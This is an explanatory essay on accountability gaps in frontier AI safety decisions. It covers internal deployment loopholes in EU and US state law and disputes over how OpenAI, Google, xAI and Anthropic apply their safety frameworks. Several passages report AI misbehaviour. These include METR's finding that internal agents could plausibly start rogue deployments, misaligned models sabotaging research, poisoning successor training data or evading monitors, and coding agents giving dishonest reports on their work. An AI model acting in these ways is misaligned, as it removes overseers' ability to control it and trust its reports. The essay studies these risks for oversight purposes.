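# Accountability gaps in AI development: how safety decisions leave outside scrutiny and how to bring them back

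## What accountability requires and how a safety decision escapes it

Accountability in AI development concerns who can make an AI company explain its decisions about risk, and what happens to the company if the explanation is bad. The few companies that train the most capable AI models choose which dangers to test for, how much danger to tolerate and when a model is ready for the public. These choices affect many people who have no say in them, and some choices never become known outside the company.

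One such decision became public in September 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decided not to release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Although this was the cautious option, it still matters who could have questioned it. A company director could have asked to see the test results. An employee could have objected, at some risk to their career. Journalists could ask what the bar was and publish any answer they received. Outside scientists could comment once the news was out, including through the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. A government official could ask for whatever information a law or an agreement entitled them to see.

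If OpenAI had read the same results more generously and released the model, nearly all of these people would have had less information, because nobody would have told them that the decision was close.

Two months later Anthropic, a rival company, paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic could presumably end the pause the same way.

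### The companies and their documents

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each sets out its main rules for itself in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do (such as help someone make a pathogen) or what it tends to do (such as deceive its user).

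When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The release therefore involved several decisions about who gets which version and with which safeguards.

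The developer also edits the card. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Most of the changes were small, such as correcting a wrong model name on some figures, but one concerned the card's description of a set of safeguards. Anthropic rightly listed the changes in a changelog. Without one, later readers could not have known that the card had changed.

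A company's internal use of its own models, in research and operations, is harder to see. It often starts before any public release, so a model can be in use for some time before a system card exists.

### Bovens's definition

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. Bovens proposed this narrow definition because people use the word for nearly anything they approve of in an institution.

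Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely providing information. He prefers the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. He counts bad publicity and vetoes as consequences.

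On this definition, transparency falls short of accountability. A published document, such as a system card, may give a forum what it needs, but it is not addressed to anyone in particular, and no particular person or body has to judge it. Consultation also falls short, because it gathers opinions before a decision but does not involve justifying or judging the decision afterwards.

Bovens was writing about public officials in the European Union, but his definition of accountability can also apply to private companies. It does not depend on delegation, so it can cover OpenAI even though nobody delegated power to the company as voters do to officials. Courts and professional bodies, for example, hold people to account without being their bosses. The purpose of accountability does change, however. Bovens gives three reasons for wanting it: to let citizens control those who govern them, to prevent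 abuse of power, and to make institutions learn from their mistakes. The first fits a company awkwardly, while the other two apply with little difficulty.

Writers on AI have already borrowed the idea. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, divides the accountability relationship into actor, forum, standards, process and implications, and treats it as real only when all five are present. This strict test is useful because a missing element is easy to overlook when the other four are strong. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reduces the forum's powers to requesting information, discussing it and imposing a sanction, and considers the view that customers could serve as the forum by refusing to deal with a developer that performs badly or explains too little. But customers are a weak forum for safety decisions, because they see the product and not the tests behind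 it, and people harmed by someone else's use of the model may never have been customers.

### Five questions to ask of any safety decision

Bovens's definition gives us five questions to ask about a decision to release a model, keep using one internally or drop a test.

1. Who decides? The answer should be a person or a committee, with a date. "The company" is too vague. Nor is the developer always the only decider, because other firms build its models into their own products. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that developers have privileged knowledge of their systems, but that the firms deploying them control much of the eventual impact. Many of those who sent the agency comments wanted accountability to follow a system through its whole life.

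2. Under whose rules? Somebody set the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. It matters whether that somebody was a legislature, a standards body or the company, and who may move the bar.

3. On whose evidence? When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in the underlying model. The finding came from what Anthropic called "our automated alignment assessment". It may well be correct. But the company was reporting on its own product from its own assessment. One alternative is an audit, an independent check of a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Another is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. In either case, look for a redaction right, which lets the company remove material from the outsiders' report before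 anyone publishes it.

4. Before which forum? Someone has to be able to demand an answer and understand it. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and warns that the social kind (interest groups, public panels) often cannot impose anything.

5. With what consequence? A fine, a blocked release, a dismissal and a humiliating hearing would all count. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. Audit offices often cannot enforce their recommendations, but they report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. Passing an unresolved finding to a body with more power, such as a board or a government agency, is called escalation.

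The third question is about evidence, whereas *LAAF* lists "process" third. Evidence deserves its own question because AI companies know much more than the people scrutinizing them. Even a forum with a perfect procedure will usually agree with the company if it has only the company's summary to go on.

An accountability gap exists when a decision affects other people and no forum has both the information and the power to judge it. The gap remains if researchers know exactly what went wrong but cannot act on it, or if a regulator can impose large fines but does not know a decision was made.

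### Bent rules, and other ways out

A rule is bent if the party being judged can write, interpret, change or suspend it. A developer might write a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach, or decide that an awkward test result does not count as reaching it. It might revise the framework shortly before a release, or invoke an exception because a competitor has gone ahead. This can happen without bad faith, because people who are under pressure to ship a product and sincerely believe it is safe tend to interpret the rule in a way that lets them ship.

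Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that this is now normal in AI safety. Developers' own frameworks largely define what "safety" means, and laws increasingly require companies to publish and follow those frameworks. In Singhal's view, this lets the party whose conduct is in question decide which risks are tolerable. Such laws help somewhat, because a company can no longer simply ignore its framework, but the company still writes it. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* goes further, claiming that companies enforce their internal rules when it is convenient and governments regulate when it is politically expedient. This is a sweeping claim from an opinion piece and needs to be checked company by company.

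A company sometimes has good reason to change its rules. Knowledge about AI advances quickly, and a company that could never revise its framework would end up enforcing rules it knew to be wrong. Outsiders can judge a change by whether the company announces it, gives its reasons and leaves the old version where people can find it.

A decision can escape outside scrutiny through timing as well as through company-written rules, and timing is the simpler way. If a law requires a report when a company releases a model, the company can use the model internally for three months before release without reporting to anyone, whatever the model is doing during that time.

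A decision can also escape outside scrutiny through a confidential arrangement. The company shows its results to a government agency or a hired evaluator, the two settle the matter between them, and neither is allowed to talk about it. The agency or evaluator does act as a forum, possibly an excellent one, but outsiders cannot tell whether it asked any hard questions.

A check can also be genuine but too narrow. An auditor may truthfully confirm that a company ran every test in its framework, and readers may take this to mean that the model is safe. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center similarly warned that it is not enough to test whether a system is capable of dangerous behaviour under the terms of its intended deployment; testers need to be able to retrain the model and attack it with specialised tools. Singhal makes a related complaint that current frameworks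 enforce limits on one component, the model, when society needs to know whether the risk of the whole deployed system is acceptable.

### What older theories add

Political scientists have long recognised that where a decision is made affects its outcome. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle, 2003) describes venue shopping as the search for the decision setting that offers the best prospects for one's goals, and credits the theory to a 1993 work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Venue shopping works because, as Baumgartner and Jones point out in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, the designers of institutions typically encourage some groups to take part and discourage others, and favour some kinds of information over others. Attention to American nuclear power, for example, once centred on the promise of cheap electricity. As that image worsened,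 rival agencies asserted their authority over the subject, which damaged the image further and drew in more agencies, and policy shifted quickly.

A developer that moves a safety question from a public regulator to a private agreement changes who gets a say. Pralle's study of Canadian forest campaigners found that venue shopping can be more experimental and less calculated than people assume. Anyone tracing an AI decision should therefore be slow to allege that the developer meant to avoid scrutiny, even though the move leaves an accountability gap regardless of intent.

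Renn (1993) wrote in *The social arena concept of risk debates* that researchers already knew a fair amount about technical risk analysis and individual risk perception, but much less about the structural factors that shape how social groups interact and influence who prevails in a conflict over risk. For AI, this means better evaluations will not settle a dispute by themselves, because the same test result can lead to a different decision in a company meeting than in a public hearing.

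Accountability is also difficult inside the company because of what Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. For example, one team might run the evaluations for a release, another summarise them, a safety lead sign the summary, and an executive who has read only the summary approve the launch. If the release goes badly, each can blame somebody else, or even the software. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists the habit of attributing moral agency to AI systems among the barriers to accountability, along with many hands and company incentives that discourage openness.

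Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is no excuse, because if it cleared one person it would clear everyone else in the same position, and nobody would be responsible. Companies developing frontier AI are tempted by the same excuse when they argue that a less careful rival will build the dangerous system anyway, and Thompson's reply seems to apply to them too. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse for an executive who should have known that the kind of error that occurred was likely. He proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch for flaws in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't.

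### The case for privacy

Companies have decent reasons for keeping some of this to themselves. The most obvious is security. A full account of how a tester got a model to help with a biological weapon would also show others how to do it, and a detailed list of weaknesses in a company's safeguards is most useful to somebody planning to get round them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, since training methods are expensive to develop and a rival could copy them from a thorough enough audit report.

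The argument from speed is more mixed. A company that discovers a serious flaw should be able to switch the model off without a hearing, but it is much less clear that it should be able to switch one on without a hearing. *Can AI be Accountable?* discusses the case for "permissionless innovation", whose supporters would say that it should, and that developers can answer for the results later. Accountability in Bovens's sense also comes mostly after the fact, so it need not delay a decision. But answering later does little good if the harm is irreversible, so the forum probably needs a veto over decisions that risk such harm.

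There can also be too much scrutiny. Public bodies often answer to several forums that apply different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He also warns that overly rigorous control can turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy.

Oliver Habryka was working on the online forum LessWrong when he wrote *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019). He argued that the larger the audience that judges you, the simpler the principles you can act on, because a very broad public will judge by the lowest common denominator of its values. He describes an organisation that makes a public statement, is misunderstood and responds by communicating less. That causes more misunderstanding, until everything the organisation says is filtered by a PR department with little interest in whether people form accurate beliefs. A large audience might judge a decision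 to release an AI model crudely, because such decisions involve uncertain tests and unpleasant trade-offs.

Habryka still wants organisations to be accountable. He recommends that a much smaller group, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, examine an organisation's actions very closely, and he wants that group's work to be visible to a wider audience. His argument therefore supports keeping some details from the public, but not from everyone.

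The weak point is the choice of group. Habryka advises people who want to behave well to pick judges they trust, but warns against judges who think too much as they do. A company with billions of dollars at stake will bend this choice in its own favour, as it does other rules. Thompson asks for overseers who are both independent and knowledgeable, and admits that the two requirements conflict, because the most useful knowledge of an organisation comes from working inside it and from friendships with the people there. Somebody who spent ten years at a frontier developer will know where to look for trouble, but may not be independent of the company if they still own shares in it.

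## Finding where a safety decision is taken, including before release

A developer makes several safety decisions about a model before releasing it. Someone approves the training run, lets the first employees use the model and chooses which of the company's computer systems it can access. An investigator can find these decisions by going through the stages of the model's life in order and asking at each one who decided, what they wrote down and who outside the company could have known. Companies divide this work differently, so the likely decision-maker is only a starting point. The company's safety framework sometimes names the actual decision-maker, and employees usually know who it was.

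### From training run to update

A large training run is expensive enough that senior executives normally have to approve it. The internal records of their decision are a budget, a booking of computing capacity and perhaps a research plan. Outsiders tend to learn about the run when the company announces the model.

Decisions about permissions are more scattered. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using software tools) can do only what its accounts allow, such as reading the company's code, changing it or starting an experiment. A team lead or system administrator can often grant these permissions in minutes, and the record is an access log or change ticket that nobody outside the company sees. This may well be the safety decision about the model made at the most junior level, but it can matter more than the decision to release it.

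Someone in research or safety leadership usually decides when staff can start using a new model, sometimes after a test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the behaviour of its Mythos Preview model before wide internal use. The public knows about this test only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

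A product team picks the customers who get early access to a model, and a safety team picks the outside testers. A contract, often confidential, records the arrangement. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, treats giving a model to a third party as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving the model to five customers therefore triggers the public report that the law requires at deployment, but giving it to five testers doesn't.

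Release is the best documented stage. The chief executive or a release committee decides whether to release the model, and the public gets a system card. After that, a product team can ship updates, and outsiders see a new version and perhaps some release notes. The law requires a new report only if the model is "substantially modified", and the developer's own framework explains how the developer judges that.

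### Why internal use deserves the closest look

Companies use models internally before release, and that use shapes what they release later. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the company's internal code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, quote both remarks and conclude that internal choices determine which systems later become public, and how soon. Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned or hacked model could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. If the company also uses the model to run evaluations, the evidence for the next release depends partly on a model that no outsider has examined.

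The internal version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. Companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request, and they connect models to code and infrastructure that customers can't reach. Kwon and Casper count a model as internal only if it is unavailable outside the company. Charnock and colleagues prefer to include any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. The broader definition is better for tracing decisions, because a model's use inside the company can remain risky after its public release.

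When a public model misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate, journalists write about it and competitors point it out. None of that happens with a model used only internally, so very little information about it gets out by itself. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before they test on people.

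In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. The public would have had no comparable assessment if the four companies had not agreed to take part.

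### Whether the law covers internal use

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice (which spells out how providers of general-purpose models can comply), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law. They found three gaps in all four, to different degrees: unclear scope, one-off checks on systems that keep changing, and regulators who lack information.

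The law's scope is hardest to work out in Europe. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service, including "for own use", and exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that a company using AI to speed up its next commercial model can't claim this exemption. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, and a purely internal model isn't obviously on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, the Act would cover most models in serious internal use, since nearly all of them have tools and connections built around them. This is plausible, but a preamble guides interpretation and doesn't bind as an article does, and Kwon and Casper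 acknowledge that key boundaries are untested. The Code also lets each company that signs it define its own risk tiers, so a developer could rate its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

California's and New York's laws both mention internal use explicitly, in nearly identical words. Both require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and how they review their safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees using the model, the length of use or the number of agents running. Kwon and Casper treat the word as the threshold for the laws' internal-use duties in general, which seems too pessimistic. In both statutes it limits only the framework's item on reviewing safeguards. It does not limit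 the separate duty to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. But if a developer never assesses a particular use, it has nothing to summarise.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and would fine those that refuse, whether or not they deploy anything. The bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", but its definition of a developer includes someone who has only taken steps to start a training run. Developers of purely internal systems could therefore be fined, so Kwon and Casper's comparison of the four regimes needs correcting where it concludes that such systems would face no enforcement. To enforce this in practice, the department would have to know that the system existed.

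### Checks on a system that keeps changing

Many safety rules assume a product with versions that someone can test before sale and review periodically. A model in internal use may have no such versions. Staff fine-tune it on company data, connect it to new tools, let it call other models and copy it for different teams. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although each change looked too small to report.

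The EU's Code handles this best, because it ties new evaluations to changes such as increased computing power or access to more tools. But the developer still judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and if it assesses each change separately, it may never find that one has.

California and New York both require developers to submit a summary of internal-use assessments every three months, but they differ on who can change that schedule. In California, the developer can set "another reasonable schedule" by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing. Under the bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, the responsible office has to agree to the change. This slightly weakens California's rule, because the reporting company can lengthen the interval itself. Neither state requires a new public report when a developer substantially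 modifies a model that stays inside the company, because that duty begins only with deployment.

The federal bill has no rule on when a changed system must be retested. It requires the department to update its oversight plan for Congress every year, but a year is a long time in AI development.

### What regulators don't know

A regulator can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. According to Kwon and Casper, a regulator can demand the facts that would show a company is covered, such as how much computing power the company used, only from companies it already knows are covered. The federal bill would entitle the Department of Energy to code, training data and the model itself, but only on request.

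New York partly solves this problem by requiring a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The office publishes a list of those who have filed. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the developer need not name any model in it. California has no register.

The developer writes the summaries that the states receive and needn't attach the underlying test data, and neither law sets up a way to check the summaries. The public gets even less, because both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. An earlier version of California's bill would have made the risk assessments for internal models public, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). New York's office may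 pass the summaries to other government bodies, including the attorney general, while California's provision on sharing reports mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

Kwon and Casper say that European regulators would mostly see a company's high-level framework for an internal model, because the detailed Model Report is not due until the company places the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due for internal models too. Developers will presumably prefer the interpretation that requires less paperwork, so the EU's AI Office should settle the question.

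Regulators also learn of some failures through incident reports under the EU's Code and the two state laws, but these reports contain little about ordinary use before anything goes wrong.

### What has changed since January 2026

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text does not define "extensively" or provide for verifying the summaries. But it lets the responsible office add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could close some of the gap without a new law.

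In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) showed that the federal evaluation bill had not moved since its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025. Attention in Congress has shifted to other proposals. A discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have developers explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and it drops the word "extensively". But it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, and deployment again means giving the model to a third party, so giving internal agents new powers would probably not count as a substantial modification.

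Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, looks better on this point. A federal official, rather than the company, would set the criteria for substantial changes to a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Its frameworks would also have to cover decisions about internal use. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further step as of September.

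As a more basic fix, Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. Duties could apply, for example, when the company relies on the system's work or when the system has access to sensitive infrastructure. A regulator would struggle to verify this from outside. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

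### What companies could publish

Even a perfect reporting duty needs somebody to say what belongs in the report. Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions about a company's internal models, covering their capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For instance, how long do agents typically work without human steering? Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? Who has access? If fifteen is too many, they would start with four:

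- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

They want a public summary, with sensitive details going to regulators or trusted outsiders. A new report would be due after any significant change in internal use, or after 90 days if that comes sooner. They prefer a separate report to an extra section in the system card, because a card appears only when a model is released and may leave out internal work unconnected to that model.

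This disclosure would have drawbacks for the companies. Competitors could learn about a developer's strategy from news that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, and might feel pressure to do the same. Details of a monitoring system could help a hacker, or the model itself, to evade it. Some of the benchmarks take a lot of work to run. A company that must publish whatever it finds may also prefer not to look very hard. Charnock and colleagues think that summaries, delays and confidential channels can address most of these problems. They don't estimate the staff time, but they expect most of the work to be in the initial setup, including an inventory of internal models. A board could reasonably expect its company to have such an inventory already.

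Their proposal is weakest at ensuring honest reports. They accept that outsiders can't easily verify the reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because written claims can later be used against them. That works only if somebody later learns what happened. An outside check like METR's helps, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers only four weeks.

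### A filled-in decision map

Suppose a large developer in California, with an office in New York, trains a model called Heron. The developer's staff use Heron from 11 January 2027 until its release on 12 April. The example is invented, but the reporting duties come from the two states' laws.

| Date | Decision | Who decides, under whose rules | Record | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
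| 1 Sept 2026 | Start the training run | Chief executive; company budget rules | Budget approval, computing schedule | Nothing |
| 11 Jan 2027 | Let 300 researchers use Heron | Head of research; company framework | Results of a one-day test, signed approval | Nothing. The last quarterly summary went to the states on 5 January |
| 8 Feb | Let Heron agents change training code without human review | Infrastructure team lead; internal access policy | Change ticket marked "minor" | Nothing |
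| 1 March | Fine-tune Heron on the company's own code | Training team; no specific rule | Training log | Nothing |
| 15 March | Give outside testers access | Head of safety; contract | Confidentiality agreement, test results | Testers see the model, and the public sees nothing |
| 5 April | Send the next quarterly summaries | Compliance lawyer; state law | Summary of January's assessment | Two state offices read it in confidence |
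| 12 April | Release Heron | Chief executive; company framework and state law | System card | The public sees the card and the model |
| 3 May | Update Heron | Product team; company's definition of "substantially modified" | Release notes | The public sees a new version, with no new risk report |

The entry to investigate is the one for 8 February, when a team lead gave Heron the power to alter the process that trains its successors. Because nobody assessed the change, the April summaries could lawfully leave it out. The system card might omit it too. An answer to the question about human review of training changes would have revealed it, but possibly not for 90 days, because the company had marked the change as minor. An auditor or director who wants to find it sooner should ask for every change to Heron's permissions since 11 January and who approved each one.

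## Checking whether a company keeps, reinterprets or changes its own safety rules

Once an investigator knows what a company decided and when, they can check the decision against the company's own rules. These are mostly in its safety framework, which may have changed since the decision. The check has four steps.

1. Fix the version. Find the framework that was in force on the day of the decision and save a copy, using the version number, a web archive or a public tracker. ConductAtlas (2026), for instance, compared copies of one OpenAI policy from 18 and 21 July 2026 and found that a single reference had changed.

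2. Find the trigger. Copy out the whole clause, including what sets it off, what the company must then do, by when and with what exceptions. Note who decides whether it applies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group settles any doubt about whether the rules cover a model.

3. Compare the clause with the system card. Check whether the company reported that the trigger applied and, if it did, whether it described every safeguard the clause requires. Read the whole card, because the introduction can be more confident than the details.

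4. Look for later edits. A company can amend a rule to fit what it has already done. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company promises to publish a changelog, with its reasons, within 30 days of a material update. A new rule could therefore be in force for a month before the public learns why.

Anyone can do this much with public documents, while a full compliance review needs internal ones too.

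The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks how large AI companies treat their safety policies. Gallagher, writing on the group's behalf, sets out its main allegations in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article alleges that OpenAI and Google interpreted their rules too generously, that xAI broke one of its rules, and that Anthropic weakened its rules and keeps a thinner set for legal purposes.

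### OpenAI's "ambiguous" clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, dated 15 April 2025, was then in force. It sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas, including cybersecurity. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and misuse. For "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model sabotages the company's research or escapes its controls.

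OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The introduction mentions "activating the associated safeguards". Much later, the card explains that OpenAI monitored the model's internal use asynchronously, so it could detect bad behaviour but not stop it in time. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

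In a note in the same part of the card, OpenAI explains why it went ahead anyway. The company says it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It says it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risks. The column of required safeguards has no such condition, although it has others, such as "for external deployment". This favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI could reply that each safeguard exists to address the risk listed beside it, and that this risk requires autonomy. At least one outsider was unsure about the clause long before the dispute. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment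 safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably".

Another part of the framework is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the arguments the company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. If OpenAI could make that argument in a safeguards report, a lack of autonomy doesn't look like a reason to skip the report.

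The evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The company's own hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis, but the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, yet assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't properly measure that either.

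OpenAI disputes the allegation. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a spokesperson said that the model had been through the full testing process, and that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

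The Midas Project seems right that OpenAI reinterpreted its rule, but it is less certain that the company broke the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks or face a fine, but OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under that law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers but doesn't list the safeguards each one requires. It is also undated, so a lawyer would first have to establish which document was OpenAI's legal framework on the day of the release.

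OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions. Anyone checking the next version should look at whether the autonomy condition has moved into the column of required safeguards. If it has, the new wording applies from then on, but the old wording still applies to the February release.

### Google's old evaluation of a new version

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether the company had published any.

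A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations", which had cleared the model for launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week and had its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

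The two scores don't prove that, because one comes from a special mode and the other from an ordinary model. A mode that uses more computing power on each puzzle could do better with the same model underneath. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. ARC-AGI-2 also measures abstract reasoning, not skill at hacking or biology. A big jump in the score is a good reason to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't replace them.

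Google's first reply still didn't address the promise that Gallagher quotes, which depends on performance, regardless of the underlying model. The second reply may mean that Google kept its promise, since the quoted words require evaluations and don't mention publishing them. Outsiders can't tell until Google says what it tested and when.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the developer of Grok, put a number in its framework, which ought to make the rule easier to check. The number comes from MASK, a test that gives a model a reason to lie and then checks whether its statement contradicts what it says it believes when asked neutrally. A model can therefore be honest on MASK and still be wrong about the facts.

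In August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher then gives a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, an "honesty rate" of 49%, "just below the threshold". This is presumably a slip for "dishonesty rate", since the threshold is a limit on lying.

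xAI's answer was that Grok Code Fast 1 was a model for coding and that the threshold didn't apply to it. There is something to this, because MASK tests what a model asserts under pressure, and a programmer mostly wants working code. But a coding agent also reports on its own work, including whether the tests passed and what it changed, and its user often relies on the report. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts as an agent.

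On these figures, xAI's release broke the rule as Gallagher describes it, and it is the clearest breach among the group's cases. Even if coding models deserve an exemption, xAI should have written it into the framework before the release. A checker should still read xAI's August 2025 framework to make sure it had none.

### Anthropic's change of policy and its second document

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

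Anthropic dropped the commitment openly, which isn't a breach. It published the new version, and senior people gave their reasons. But a commitment gives outsiders little protection if the company can cancel it when it becomes burdensome. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, writing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

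The old pause commitment was also weaker than it sounded. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes this clause. Comparing only the pause commitments in versions 2.2 and 3.0 would overstate the change.

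A separate allegation concerns Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it to satisfy SB 53, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. By this account, the framework is legally binding but promises little, so the detailed promises in the policy remain voluntary.

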